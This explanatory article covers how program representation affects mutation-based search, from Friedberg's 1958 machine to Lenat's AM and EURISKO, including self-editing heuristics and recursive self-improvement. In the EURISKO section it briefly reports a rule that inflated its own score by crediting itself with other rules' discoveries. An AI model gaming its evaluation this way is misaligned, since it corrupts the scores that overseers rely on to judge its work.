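# How programs and heuristics can be represented so that random edits improve them

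## Why do random edits usually break a program?

In computing, a mutation is an edit that a person or a machine makes to a program without knowing whether it will help. Since the late 1950s, researchers have tried to make computers improve programs by mutation. The machine changes the program's text at random, runs the new version, and keeps the change only if the result is better. Biological evolution works on DNA in a broadly similar way. The method is appealing because people only need to know how to recognise a solution, not how to find one. But most random changes to ordinary code stop it from working.

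How often random edits break a rule, program or network depends on its representation, the written form that the edits change. For example, "17" and "seventeen" mean the same number, but replacing one digit of "17" with another digit always produces a number, while replacing one letter of "seventeen" with another letter always produces a misspelling.

A system that works by mutation also needs an improver, which proposes edits and selects among them. The improver uses a procedure called a mutation operator to make random changes, and an evaluator (a test, score or rule) to decide which edits to keep. The hit rate is the share of edits that yield something new and useful. A search is quick if the hit rate is one in ten, but may never end if it is one in ten million.

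All this also holds for heuristics. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, with conditions and actions, that guides a search without guaranteeing success. A program can store its heuristics as text and edit them, including the ones it uses to make edits. This can lead to recursive self-improvement, in which a system's gains also make it better at finding further gains, so the hit rate matters well beyond writing small programs.

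### Three edits to one function

Here is a short function in Python, a common programming language. It goes through a list of numbers and counts the even ones.

```
def count(numbers):
    total = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if is_even(n):
            total = total + 1
    return total
```

The table shows how three kinds of edit affect the program when the input is the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 7. The correct answer is 2.

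| Edit | New text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change one character | `fpr n in numbers:` | Python cannot parse it, so nothing runs |
| Swap an operator | `total = total * 1` | It runs and returns 0, for this list and every other |
| Replace the predicate | `if is_prime(n):` | It runs and returns 4, the count of the primes |

A predicate is a test that gives yes or no, such as "is this number even?". The third edit leaves a sound function that computes something related to the old one. The edit is a bug for a programmer who wants to count even numbers, but it may be a discovery for a system that searches for interesting functions. Douglas Lenat's AM, a 1970s program that looked for new concepts in mathematics, relied on edits of roughly this kind.

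A mutation operator that replaces one of the twelve characters in the last line, `return total`, with a different lower-case letter can make 301 edits, and all of them break the function. Of these, 150 change the word `return`, and Python rejects the text. The other 151 parse, but the line now refers to a name that does not exist, so the function crashes when it gets there. By contrast, an operator that only replaces the predicate with another from a library of twenty such tests (even, odd, prime, square and so on) can make nineteen edits, and all nineteen give a function that runs and counts something.

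The function is the same in both cases, but the unit of change is a single character in the first and a named, meaningful part in the second. Locality is the degree to which small changes in the text cause small changes in behaviour, and a string of characters has low locality. Swapping `+` for `*` changes one character and wipes out the function's whole output, while changing `is_even` to `is_prime` alters more of the text but leaves the counting intact.

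To make the predicate edit safe, somebody had to write twenty number tests in the same form, so that any one could replace another. They also had to choose tests that were worth having. A good representation contains knowledge about the subject, and the random edits draw on it.

Other edits are neutral, meaning that they change a program's text but not its measured behaviour. Changing `total + 1` to `1 + total`, for example, does not affect what the function returns. An edit can be neutral under one evaluator and fatal under another. Suppose the evaluator runs one test, the list 2, 3, 4, with an expected answer of 2. The list contains two even numbers and two primes, so the program still passes after `is_even` is changed to `is_prime`. The edit counts as neutral, although the function now does a different job. A longer list could reveal the difference. Any estimate of the share of harmless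 edits must therefore specify how the programs were checked.

### What testing after each edit buys

Robustness is the share of edits that leave a program working, whether or not they improve it. If robustness is about 30% and edits act independently, the program still works after two edits with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, and after ten with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. A system that tested the program only after every ten edits would need about 170,000 batches, or 1.7 million edits, on average for each batch that left a working program.

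Testing after every edit greatly reduces the number of tries needed. The system makes one edit, runs the test, and goes back to its saved copy if the test fails. If 30% of edits leave the program working, ten surviving edits take about 33 tries. In general, if a share *q* of edits leaves the program working, accumulating *k* surviving edits takes an average of 1/*q*^*k* attempts at the whole sequence without testing, or *k*/*q* single edits with a test after each. Even when *q* is 90%, a hundred untested edits in a row succeed only about once in 38,000 attempts, while testing after each edit takes about 111 tries.

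Real edits are not quite independent. Several may fall in code that never runs, and occasionally one undoes another. But two edits that are harmless alone can break the program together, for instance when each removes one of two redundant checks. These effects change the exact figures, but errors still compound in the same way when nothing stops them.

Most programs that survive an edit work exactly as they did before, so improvements are much rarer than survivors. Suppose that 30% of edits leave a program working and one in a thousand makes it better. Out of a thousand edits, 700 then break the program, 299 leave it working but no better, and one improves it. The system therefore needs about a thousand tries per improvement, compared with about three per survivor. Testing lets it reject the broken programs but doesn't reduce the number of tries.

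A program can be completely robust to random edits and still have a hit rate of zero. If it starts with a long comment, which the computer ignores, and the mutation operator changes only letters in that comment, every edit leaves the program working but none improves it. A designer who aimed only for robustness would end up with something like this.

A pass-or-fail test is enough to reject broken programs, but not to find improvements. It can't rank two programs that both pass, or show how close a failing program came. To pick out the one better program from the 299 other survivors, the system needs a score that rises with even slight improvements. For many problems nobody has such a score, and a function one edit away from correct can return the same wrong answer as gibberish.

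### When the improver is part of the text

So far, the program being edited has been separate from the improver, which makes and tests the edits and is not itself edited. A bad edit is then easy to undo, because the improver restores the old copy when a test fails. Self-modification removes this protection, because a bad edit can damage the part of the program that would have found and repaired it.

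Somewhere in an improver there is likely to be a line such as this:

```
if new_score > old_score: keep(new_version)
```

A similar edit to the one that ruined the counting function could change `>` to `<` in the condition for keeping edits. The system would then keep every edit that makes things worse and discard every edit that helps, without crashing or reporting an error. If the edit instead made the condition always true, the system would keep every edit it tried, and its odds would return to the 6 in a million of untested edits.

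A system that makes random edits to its own improver would usually break it before improving anything, even if few of the edits fall there. As a rough calculation, suppose one edit in a hundred falls on the improver, 70% of those break it, and nothing outside checks or restores it. Each edit then has a 0.7% chance of disabling the search. The probability that the improver is still intact is about one half after a hundred edits and less than one in a thousand after a thousand edits, which is the average wait for one improvement at the rate assumed above.

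The obvious remedy is to keep a sound copy of the improver where the edits can't change it, and to test each new version against that copy. This works, but testing an improver takes much longer than testing a counting function, because the improver has to run long enough to see whether the edits it finds are any good. The part that does the checking must also stay fixed, so the system can't improve all of itself.

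### Friedberg's learning machine

Richard Friedberg tested random edits in *A Learning Machine*, a 1958 paper in IBM's research journal. Computers had long been able to alter their own instructions. *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959), a computer conference paper, described the novelty as letting the machine make the alterations at random and monitoring the result to give them direction. In the terms used above, Friedberg combined a mutation operator with an evaluator.

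Friedberg also added a way to learn from the results. A program in his machine occupied a set of locations, each of which could hold any of various instructions. When a run succeeded, it was hard to tell which instruction was responsible, since all of them took part. So for each location, he favoured the instruction that had most often accompanied a successful result. He tested this principle experimentally and reported limited success.

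A rule that credits single instructions whenever the program succeeds can go wrong. An instruction that does nothing still gets credit for successes it didn't cause. A worse problem is that instructions depend on one another. Suppose a program has two locations, each holding instruction A or B, and works only when the two match. If both are filled at random, half of all runs succeed. In either location, A and B each go with success half the time, so their scores stay level however long the machine keeps count, even though the choice of instructions determines whether the program works. Scores for single instructions help only to the extent that an instruction's value doesn't depend on the others, and in machine code it often does. For example, an instruction that reads a memory cell is useful only if another instruction has put the right value there.

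In the second part of *A Learning Machine*, Friedberg, Dunham and North (1959) set out to improve the machine's performance, and ran machines without the scoring mechanism for comparison. They concluded that grading individual instructions can aid learning, but this doesn't show that the whole method is a practical way to obtain programs.

*Some experiments in machine learning* judged the technique far from a feasible way to program a computer, because it had taken several hundred thousand errors to reach the first successful trial on one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could think of. These figures deserve some caution because they come from a contemporary critic whose paper went on to look for shorter methods. The argument built on them is sound for a larger task made of two such tasks that the machine must get right at the same moment. If a random attempt has a one in *N* chance of solving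 one task, it has a one in *N* squared chance of solving both, so the larger task takes *N* times as long. With *N* at several hundred thousand, the paper estimated that the larger task would take perhaps a million computer hours, which implies a few hours for the simple task alone.

As with untested edits, solving the parts one at a time takes far fewer attempts than solving them all at once. If each task takes *N* = 300,000 attempts on average, solving two together takes 90 billion. If the machine can solve the first and keep the solution before starting on the second, it needs only 600,000. Friedberg and colleagues similarly found that it helped to partition problems and deal with the parts in order of difficulty. They also treated the automatic debugging of programs as a special case of machine search. Debugging suits a method that does badly when it starts from scratch, because a program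 with one bug is already close to a program that works.

The reduction from 90 billion to 600,000 requires that the evaluator can detect that the first part is solved while the second is still wrong, and that the search for the second part doesn't change the first. Neither condition holds by default in a program where every instruction can overwrite what another has stored. Someone has to design the problem or the language so that each part can be solved separately.

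## Why did edits to Lisp code give AM real mathematics?

Friedberg's machine did poorly on even the simplest tasks. Less than twenty years later, Lenat's AM started with a few ideas about sets and arrived at multiplication and prime numbers, partly by editing short pieces of code. Lenat's (1976) Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM*, presented the program as a model of how mathematicians come up with concepts worth studying. The program proposed concepts and conjectures but did not attempt proofs.

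### Concepts, heuristics and the agenda

AM began with 115 concepts, such as set, union, deletion and equality, but no numbers. Each concept was a record with about 25 fields, which Lenat called facets, for things like its definition, examples, generalisations and "worth", a score for how promising it was. Most of the fields started blank, and all the program did was pick a field and try to fill it in. This sometimes produced a new concept with blank fields of its own, so the possible work grew quickly.

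About 250 heuristics guided the choice. Some proposed tasks, some carried them out, and others rated the results. Proposed tasks went onto an agenda, a list that recorded the reasons for doing each one. AM repeatedly took the task with the best reasons and ran the heuristics that applied to it. For example, if AM had looked for things that satisfy a predicate and ten times as many failed as passed, one heuristic proposed a looser version of the predicate.

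AM discarded uninteresting results, stored mildly interesting ones inside an existing record, and gave very interesting ones records of their own. The heuristics therefore both proposed changes and selected which ones to keep. They rated concepts by how interesting they seemed, since there was no correct answer to check against.

### Editing a definition

The definition field could hold a short function in the programming language Lisp. For many concepts, this function was a predicate that returned true for any example of the concept. A Lisp expression is a list in parentheses, with a function's name followed by its inputs, so `(add 2 3)` gives 5. Because Lisp programs have the same form as Lisp data, one program can easily take another apart and change it.

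Consider SetOfSets, the concept of a set whose members are all sets. In a simplified Lisp, its predicate looks like this:

```
(and (is-set x)
     (every is-set x))
```

The first line checks that `x` is a set, and the second checks that every member of `x` is a set. If sets are stored as lists without repeated members, as is common in Lisp, an edit can replace `is-set` with `is-list` in the first line, the second, or both. The table shows what each version accepts.

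| Test on `x` | Test on its members | Concept | Accepts `((1 2) (1 2))`? | Accepts `((1 1) (3))`? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is-set` | `is-set` | Set of sets | No | No |
| `is-list` | `is-set` | List of sets | Yes | No |
| `is-set` | `is-list` | Set of lists | No | Yes |
| `is-list` | `is-list` | List of lists | Yes | Yes |

Each edit produces a concept that a mathematician would recognise. Each new concept is also more general than the old one, because every set of sets still passes. The program can make these edits without checking for either property, just by swapping one named test for another of the same kind.

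*EURISKO* (1983), Lenat's paper on AM's successor, lists some of the basic edits: function substitution, composition, argument elimination, recursion elimination and loop unwinding. Function substitution swaps one function for another, such as `is-set` for `is-list`. Composition feeds the output of one function into another, so doubling composed with itself multiplies by four. Argument elimination leaves a function with fewer inputs, for example by using one input twice, which turns multiplication, *x* × *y*, into squaring, *x* × *x*. Recursion elimination removes a function's call to itself, which is usually on a smaller piece of its input. Loop unwinding writes out the passes of a loop as separate steps.

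### From equal sets to prime numbers

AM searched for examples of equal sets and found very few, so a heuristic generated a looser version of equality. The new predicate was true whenever two structures had the same length, and Lenat described it as a rudimentary precursor to the natural numbers.

Very little code has to change for this. Here is a function that tests whether two lists are equal, again in simplified Lisp:

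```
(define (same x y)
  (if (or (atom x) (atom y))
      (eq x y)
      (and (same (first x) (first y))
           (same (rest x) (rest y)))))
```

An atom is a single item or the empty list. The function compares the first items of the two lists, then calls itself on the remainder, and continues until it finds a difference or a list runs out. If an edit deletes the call that compares the first items, the function only removes items from both lists in step and checks that they run out together, so it tests whether the lists have the same length. Deleting the call on the remainder instead gives a test of whether two plain lists begin with the same item. Changing `and` to `or` gives a test that two plain lists pass if they match at some position or have the same length. All three edits leave a function that runs, and the same-length test leads to arithmetic.

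A program that can test lists for equal length still needs objects to represent numbers before it can work with them. Lenat gave AM an operation called Canonize, which looks for a function that converts objects to a standard form, so that two objects pass the loose test exactly when their standard forms pass the strict one. For equal length, the function can replace every item in a list with the same token. The lists `(a b c)` and `(x y z)` both become `(T T T)`, which can stand for the number 3.

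Joining two lists of tokens then adds the numbers they represent. To multiply 2 by 3, a program can replace each token in `(T T)` with a copy of `(T T T)` and join the results, which gives six tokens. AM's starting concepts included operations for replacing all the members of a structure and for joining structures.

The next steps used two general heuristics. The first was to consider the inverse of any interesting function. The inverse of multiplication takes a number such as 12 and returns the ways to write it as a product, which gives its divisors (1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12). The second took any function whose outputs can be ordered and picked out the inputs that give extreme outputs. If the function returns a number's divisors and the outputs are ordered by the number of divisors, the low end starts with 1, which has one divisor, followed by the primes, which have two each. AM also proposed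 the high end, numbers with unusually many divisors. For example, 12 has more divisors than any smaller number. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied such numbers sixty years earlier.

In another case, AM restricted addition to primes, so that two primes had to add up to a third. Two odd primes always have an even sum greater than 2, which can't be prime. One of the two must therefore be 2, and the other must be two less than the sum. The restricted operation picks out pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Mathematicians still can't prove that there are infinitely many such pairs. The pairs were already well known, but Lenat considered AM's way of defining them novel.

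AM also conjectured that every number is a product of primes in only one way. On its own, it found no mathematics that mathematicians didn't already know, and some of its concepts were worthless. One of these, made by composing set insertion with equality, checked whether *x* equals *y* and then put the answer, true or false, into the set *z*.

Lenat's later program EURISKO gives a rough idea of how often AM succeeded. Starting from the same set theory, EURISKO spent about half its time on useful concepts and theorems and a quarter on awful concepts, which was "still a bit better" than AM had done. These are shares of running time, so they don't directly give the share of edits that were useful. Even so, a search that spent nearly as much time on useful results as on useless ones was far more productive than Friedberg's.

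### Lenat's explanation

At first, Lenat credited the heuristics, and concluded that a few hundred of them could guide the invention of worthwhile concepts. But AM stopped making discoveries, and no "generation of automated super-mathematicians" followed (Haase, 1987, *Discovery Systems*). Lenat thought AM needed new heuristics for the fields it had opened up, and tried to produce them with the same kinds of edit.

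This went badly and changed Lenat's view of why AM had worked. Heuristics were also pieces of Lisp code, but he found that editing a useful heuristic almost always produced a useless one, and often one that was worse than useless. He now described AM as essentially an automatic programming system. He argued that its edits often produced useful mathematical concepts only because Lisp and mathematics are closely related. McCarthy had built ties to the foundations of mathematics into Lisp, so common mathematical ideas tend to have short definitions in it. Lenat and Brown set out to explain the success of both AM and Eurisko in a 1983 conference paper, *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. In a longer journal version in 1984, they gave representation a "crucial and unique role" in forming theories.

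Short definitions make useful edits easier to find by chance. Suppose a definition consists of five symbols, each from a vocabulary of twenty. There are 5 × 19 = 95 ways to replace one symbol. If one of them gives a particular useful concept, a random replacement finds it about once in 95 tries. Now suppose that in a less suitable language, the original concept and the useful one each need ten symbols from the same size of vocabulary, and their definitions differ in four places. There are about 27 million ways to change four symbols out of ten. The search has to make all four changes at once unless some of the partly changed versions are useful enough for the evaluator to keep.

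Lenat's experience with heuristics is evidence for this explanation, because the language and the edits stayed the same while the subject changed, and the hit rate fell sharply. But the heuristics were also much larger than the mathematical definitions, and an edit has more ways to go wrong in a large program. Lenat also estimated that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, since the heuristic may have to generate a dozen concepts before anyone can tell whether it is any good. Some of the difference could therefore come from the size of the programs or from weaker testing. Size is not an entirely separate explanation, though, because a language that suits a subject is one that can express its ideas in short programs.

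If a concept counts as a hit when people recognise it, AM's hit rate also depends on what those people know. Lenat and Brown asked "where the meaning really resides" in concepts that a program discovers. A function that compares the lengths of two lists is a test of numerical equality only to a reader who already has the idea of number. Someone who knows a lot of mathematics and looks through many short Lisp functions will recognise some of them, however the program wrote them. This doesn't make AM's results an illusion, because the program went on to use its numbers to define multiplication and primes.

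### What the written account left out

These explanations were hard to judge because nobody could tell from the thesis exactly what the program did. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM as a case study of a wider problem in artificial intelligence, where researchers built large, impressive programs without making their theoretical content clear. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure". The journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed their critique immediately before Lenat and Brown's article.

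The published heuristics were also unclear in places. One applied when two expressions were "structurally similar", a phrase the thesis didn't define. Another raised the priority of any task involving a concept the user had recently mentioned, so the user could steer the search. If a vague English sentence stands for a page of specialised code, a reader can't tell whether a discovery came from a general rule or from something the programmer had put into the code.

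In his reply, Lenat agreed with the critics' general point and conceded that parts of the thesis were sloppy. The published list had 243 rules, but the program had only about 150, some of them very big, because he had listed separately some rules that were combined into one large rule in the code. He defended his description of the control structure and said that the complexity lay in the rules. He also called writing and testing tiny Lisp programs a fundamental source of AM's power.

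That reply fits his later explanation but also confirms that the published rules did not fully describe the program. A researcher who rebuilt AM from the thesis and got poor results would not have known whether the theory was wrong or the rebuilt program lacked some unpublished code.

### Could the operators alone have done it?

In October 1987, Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, suggested a different explanation in AIList, an electronic digest for researchers. AM may have succeeded because its operators for creating concepts generated a space dense in interesting mathematics (Dietterich 1987, *Lenat's AM program*). If so, neither the heuristics nor Lisp was essential. A brute-force search with the same operators would also find the concepts, using more computation but still a manageable amount, and the definitions could be in any language, because AM very rarely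 mutated them.

Dietterich's evidence came from Wei-Min Shen, then a student at Carnegie Mellon. Shen had developed a set of operators that, applied by brute force, rediscovered addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, doubling, halving, squaring, square roots, exponentiation, logarithms and iterated exponentiation. The operators did not change the internal representation of the starting concepts.

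The table illustrates how a few operators could be enough. It starts from adding one and uses only three: repeat a function, give it the same number for both inputs, and reverse it. These may not be Shen's own set, but AM's starting concepts included versions of all three, called Repeat, Coalesce and Invert-an-operation.

| Function | Repeat it | Use one number twice | Reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
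| Add one | Addition | Needs two inputs | Subtract one |
| Addition | Multiplication | Doubling | Subtraction |
| Multiplication | Exponentiation | Squaring | Division |
| Exponentiation | Iterated exponentiation | *x* to the power *x* | Logarithm |

Reversing doubling and squaring gives halving and square roots, which completes Shen's list. All eleven functions can be reached from adding one in at most four steps. Three operators applied in every possible order generate at most 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 functions within four steps, so at least one in eleven is on the list. A program could try all of the generated functions without any heuristics.

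Guidance becomes more important as the search goes deeper. Within ten steps, the same three operators can generate up to about 89,000 functions. Composition makes the number grow even faster, because it can combine any two functions the program already has. Dietterich expected brute force to take only polynomially more work than a guided search, meaning that the extra work would grow as a power of the problem's size rather than multiply with every step. That is plausible as long as the interesting concepts lie close to the starting point.

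The thesis contains some evidence that AM did not depend on precise guidance. Lenat tampered with AM in several ways and found it more robust than he had expected. But a few key concepts, such as equality, greatly affected what it did. AM was almost as productive after he added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry. These results suggest that the starting material mattered more than the fine tuning of the search, although they don't show that AM could have worked without heuristics.

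Dietterich's explanation is close to Lenat's. Both say that the search worked because useful concepts were close together, but Lenat attributed this to the language of the definitions and Dietterich to the operators that combined them. An operator such as Repeat treats multiplication as a single unit, regardless of the code inside it. In effect, it works in a small language whose words are whole mathematical functions, and somebody had to choose those functions. Shen knew which concepts AM had reached when he chose his operators, so his success doesn't show how easily someone could find equally good operators for an unexplored subject.

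More than ten years after AM, Dietterich wrote that nobody had rigorously tested any of the explanations, including his own, which he was then testing. Shen's result is the closest thing to an independent check, and it shows that a program can reach much of AM's arithmetic without editing Lisp definitions. But Dietterich's list begins with addition, which a program can only reach once it has numbers. AM got its numbers by loosening the definition of equality, which required changing the inside of a definition. AM's source code survives, so someone could still count how many of its discoveries depended on such edits.

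## How did EURISKO make its own rules editable?

Lenat started on EURISKO in 1976 by letting the heuristics that had guided AM edit one another. Almost all the edited rules were useless, but he did not think of changing their form until 1979.

Each heuristic was a record with nearly everything important in two fields. IF held the conditions for using the rule and THEN held its actions, and each was a single block of Lisp, often more than a page long. By contrast, AM's definition of a set of sets had two short lines, each of which did one thing. A page of THEN code might look for examples, create a concept, adjust some scores and print a message, with nothing to mark where one task ended and the next began. A mutation operator that swapped or deleted a piece of this code therefore had no information about which task it was changing.

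EURISKO stores each concept or rule as a unit, a record whose named fields are called slots. Lenat broke up the blocks of code by replacing IF and THEN with dozens of narrow slots, which cut the average piece of code in a slot from 60 lines to 3. As the code shrank, the operators that had failed before began to produce a high percentage of valuable heuristics, though he gave no figure.

### From two blocks to dozens of slots

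Lenat found new slots by searching the existing IF and THEN code for passages that many rules shared. Many rules, for instance, printed something just before they finished, so he defined a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the print commands from the THEN blocks into it in a shorter form. They could be shorter because their shared details were now in the slot's definition, where an edit to a single rule couldn't damage them. He did the same for one kind of test or action after another until no IF or THEN block remained. EURISKO itself later proposed some new slots.

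AM had a rule that loosened a predicate when almost nothing satisfied it. The table shows how that rule might look in slots. The slot names are Lenat's, and the contents are a simplified illustration.

| Slot | Contents |
|---|---|
| IfPotentiallyRelevant | The concept is a predicate |
| IfTrulyRelevant | It has returned true in fewer than one in ten trials |
| IfEnoughTime | At least one minute remains |
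| ThenDefineNewConcepts | Copy the predicate and loosen one test in the copy |
| ThenFinallyPrint | The name of the new predicate |
| Worth | 600 |

An edit could change "one in ten" to "one in five", copy a time limit from another rule, or replace "loosen" with "tighten". Each edit leaves a rule that runs and does something a person could describe. The third edit produces a bad rule, since it makes a rarely satisfied predicate even harder to satisfy, but a few trials would show that it is bad.

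An edit to a small piece of code is less likely to break something else, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that changing one line in a block has an independent 3% chance of breaking each of the other lines. The other lines would all still work about 17% of the time in a block of 60 lines, and about 94% of the time in a block of 3. This assumes that lines in different slots don't depend on one another. Cutting a program into short pieces at random would leave every dependency in place, including those between pieces. Lenat cut the code where one job ended and another began, which should keep most dependencies inside a slot.

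Lenat needed a language that let him add new kinds of slot freely. *Overview of EURISKO* (Greiner, 1981), a draft by one of his collaborators, explains that existing languages for storing knowledge suited the problems their designers had in mind but often failed on others. Greiner, Greg Harris and Lenat therefore built RLL, the Representation Language Language, in which every kind of slot has a unit of its own. A user or a program can change the language by editing those units.

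The IsA slot, for example, lists the sets to which a concept belongs. Its unit specifies that each entry must represent a set, that any concept may have the slot, and that its inverse is the Examples slot. When EURISKO adds "weapon" to the energy gun's IsA slot, it also adds the energy gun to the Examples slot of "weapon". One edit therefore updates both lists, which a programmer would otherwise have to keep consistent.

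### Why a slot's purpose matters

Short pieces of code are not enough by themselves, because the same text can do different jobs in different rules. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat (1983) illustrated this with three rules that recommend lime for cleaning up spills of sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid, respectively. If the lime runs out, a program might replace it with lye, the most similar chemical, in all three rules.

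The new rules work for acetic and hydrochloric acid, where the lime only has to neutralise the acid. The new rule for sulphuric acid fails because lime also forms an insoluble compound that settles out, while lye forms a soluble one. All three original rules contain the same words, "use lime", so the text doesn't show which substitution will fail. If each rule also recorded why it used lime, a program could make the two good substitutions and look for an alternative for the third.

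A slot's name roughly indicates what the code in it is for. Code in the slot ThenDefineNewConcepts creates new units, usually by copying an old unit with some changes, and takes about ten seconds for each. An operator can therefore edit that code as a procedure for making concepts. EURISKO could also detect some bad edits from the slot's purpose alone. IfPotentiallyRelevant is meant to be a much quicker check than IfTrulyRelevant, and Lenat reported that the program had many times detected and corrected a machine-made rule in which IfPotentiallyRelevant was slower.

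One rule generated so many ideas that it used a great deal of computing time. EURISKO applied the rule to itself and added a condition to the rule's IfPotentiallyRelevant slot, so that the new version ran only when there was plenty of time. The new version proved more useful, and EURISKO eventually archived the original. The edit was safe because it added a condition to a slot that already contained conditions.

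EURISKO could also generate heuristics by working through combinations of slots. Lenat described a general rule that looks for two slots of a unit that can hold the same type of value, then writes a heuristic that recommends studying cases where the two values are equal. A function has slots for its first input, its second input and its output. Pairing the two inputs gives the advice to use one value for both. Pairing the first input with the output gives the advice to look for fixed points, which are values that a function leaves unchanged. Both are good advice, which shows that the method can produce good heuristics, although the first was not new because AM already had it.

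### The failed edit to H12

Lenat described one unsuccessful edit step by step. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, and another heuristic recommended generalising anything with such a record. H12's IfPotentiallyRelevant slot joined its conditions with AND, so all of them had to hold. EURISKO copied H12 and changed AND to OR in the copy, so that any one condition was enough.

Slots had made this kind of edit safe, so the new rule ran, but it was no more useful than H12. It passed the quick first check much more often than H12 did, but it was truly relevant no more often, and the quick check took about as long as before. The edit had changed only how many cases reached the second check. Lenat found that a surprising fraction of attempts to generalise heuristics produced rules not perceptibly different from the originals.

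EURISKO deleted the new rule and wrote several others, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in an If slot of a heuristic. Another was never to generalise an IfPotentiallyRelevant slot, and a third was never to change the main connective in any slot. A single failure wasn't enough to tell which rule was right, and most were probably too sweeping. EURISKO therefore gave each rule only some chance of being followed and recorded how well each one worked. It eventually kept the first rule and a variant of the second.

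The second rule comes closest to identifying the cause. If a quick check only screens out cases that the full check would reject anyway, loosening it can't make a heuristic apply more widely. But EURISKO reached its rules by trying them out and depended on records that were sometimes misleading. For example, one rule earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name as a discoverer of other rules' conjectures.

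The rules EURISKO kept governed its later edits, so it had changed part of how it improved itself. This is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale. Lenat did not report how many bad edits the new rules prevented or how many good ones they blocked, so the size of the gain is unknown.

### Fleets for a war game

EURISKO's best-known results came from *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a trillion-credit budget. Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the game to the program. He made the unit for the energy gun by copying and editing the one for nuclear missiles, so the format suited human editors too.

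Each ship had about 50 parameters, such as armour and agility, and each parameter had roughly ten values, so there were some 10⁵⁰ possible designs for a single ship. EURISKO started with a fleet of twenty large ships. Its mutation operators changed the number of ships, their size and their weapons. It discarded illegal fleets, then simulated battles between the rest. A battle took between 2 and 30 minutes.

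At first the mutations were random. After each battle, EURISKO compared the two fleets and wrote several rules that would each have favoured the winner. It checked these rules against recorded battles. If more than one survived, it designed fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, then made them fight. The rules that passed these tests restricted later mutations.

One of EURISKO's rules was to choose a value that was nearly, but not quite, extreme. The final fleet had 96 ships when the limit was 100, and the ships' agility was just above the minimum. Such a rule can greatly reduce the search. If it narrows ten candidate values to two for each of 50 parameters, the number of possible ships falls from 10⁵⁰ to about 10¹⁵.

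The fleet won the American national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the project had played the game before. Most opponents brought about twenty ships, each with one enormous weapon. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost about 15 of its 96 ships in the first exchange of fire, and the opponent lost about 5 of 20. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships and the opponent had one. The organisers then changed the rules, and in 1982 EURISKO won again with a very different fleet. Most of the 1981 ships were slow and heavily armoured, while most of the 1982 ships were fast and had no armour. Many of the old designs had become illegal or useless, but most of the general heuristics still worked.

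Both fleets relied on loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew size to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. The 1982 fleet included a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it wouldn't slow down the others. Since the simulator and the tournament used the same rules, these were correct ways to win. Lenat acknowledged that they might have little application to real naval design.

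He also did much of the selecting. About every twelve hours of computer time, he removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he liked. The program had used 1,300 hours by the time he wrote the paper, so he would have intervened about a hundred times. He divided the credit for the win 60/40 in his favour, and wrote that neither he nor the program could have won alone.

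*Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* (Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons, 1982) describes a morning when Lenat noticed that a fleet had lost everything except a small lifeboat, which no weapon could hit. A mutation had produced the lifeboat, but EURISKO had scored it too low. Lenat recognised its value and made sure that the tournament fleet included one. In the final round in 1981, he pointed out to his opponent that if EURISKO were losing, it could leave only this ship at the front while the others withdrew for repairs. The opponent surrendered without fighting.

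### Circuits

EURISKO's work on microchips shows more clearly how representation affects what a search finds, because the researchers tried several ways to describe the same devices. They wanted to design chips with components stacked in three dimensions. The program generated a device, worked out how its outputs depended on its inputs, and checked whether the device did anything useful.

The first descriptions used pieces of semiconductor and operations such as placing two pieces side by side or applying an electric field. EURISKO soon rediscovered several standard components, including two kinds of transistor. Lenat and colleagues were not surprised, because these devices had short descriptions in the language they had chosen. AM had benefited in the same way from the short definitions that mathematical ideas have in Lisp.

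The program would have needed a lot of physics knowledge to go further at this level. The researchers considered a more abstract description that recorded only which regions conducted to which, but most designs that looked efficient in it were geometrically impossible. They settled on a level in between, which represented a device as an arrangement of equal-sized tiles of metal or semiconductor.

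A systematic search of tile arrangements found few useful designs. When heuristics guided the search, a rule that favoured symmetry almost immediately led to a seven-tile device that computed two logical functions at once. Gibbons, an electronics professor at Stanford, made the device in his laboratory in April 1982. The difference between the two searches suggests that the heuristics added something beyond the choice of tiles, although the article does not give comparable counts of the candidates each search tried.

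Lenat put the hit rate at about one interesting device in 500 plausible candidates. He thought a rate of one in a billion would have been too low for the computers of the 1980s to be useful, and at one in five nobody would need a program. The figure is hard to compare with others because it leaves out candidates the program had already rejected as implausible, and because a device could count as interesting if it was better than known designs in only one respect, such as size or power use.

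One circuit came from a faulty edit. A heuristic recommended splitting definitions joined by AND into their parts. In Lisp, AND runs its tests in order and stops at the first failure, so an early test can prevent a later one from running on invalid input. Here, the early tests checked that a position lay inside the grid of tiles, and the last test examined its neighbour. Without the early tests, tiles on the right-hand edge had neighbours on the left-hand edge.

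This edit led to a very small design for a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. The design doesn't work on a flat chip, but Lenat noted that it would work on a strip whose ends are joined after a half-twist. The flip-flop was a lucky exception, since the same kind of edit caused errors elsewhere in EURISKO.

### Mathematics and simulated evolution

In mathematics, EURISKO began with about 200 concepts and considered another thousand in roughly 500 hours. Lenat reported that the program, and later a person, rated 200 of the new concepts as interesting. These included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful kinds of slot. On average, EURISKO found one valuable heuristic for about every 90 concepts it considered, or every 45 hours.

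One of the new heuristics was to look for a fast way to compute an inverse function before using it. EURISKO derived this after finding that multiplying numbers was quick but listing all the ways to factorise them was slow. The advice is sensible but applies to any slow operation. None of the new heuristics was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

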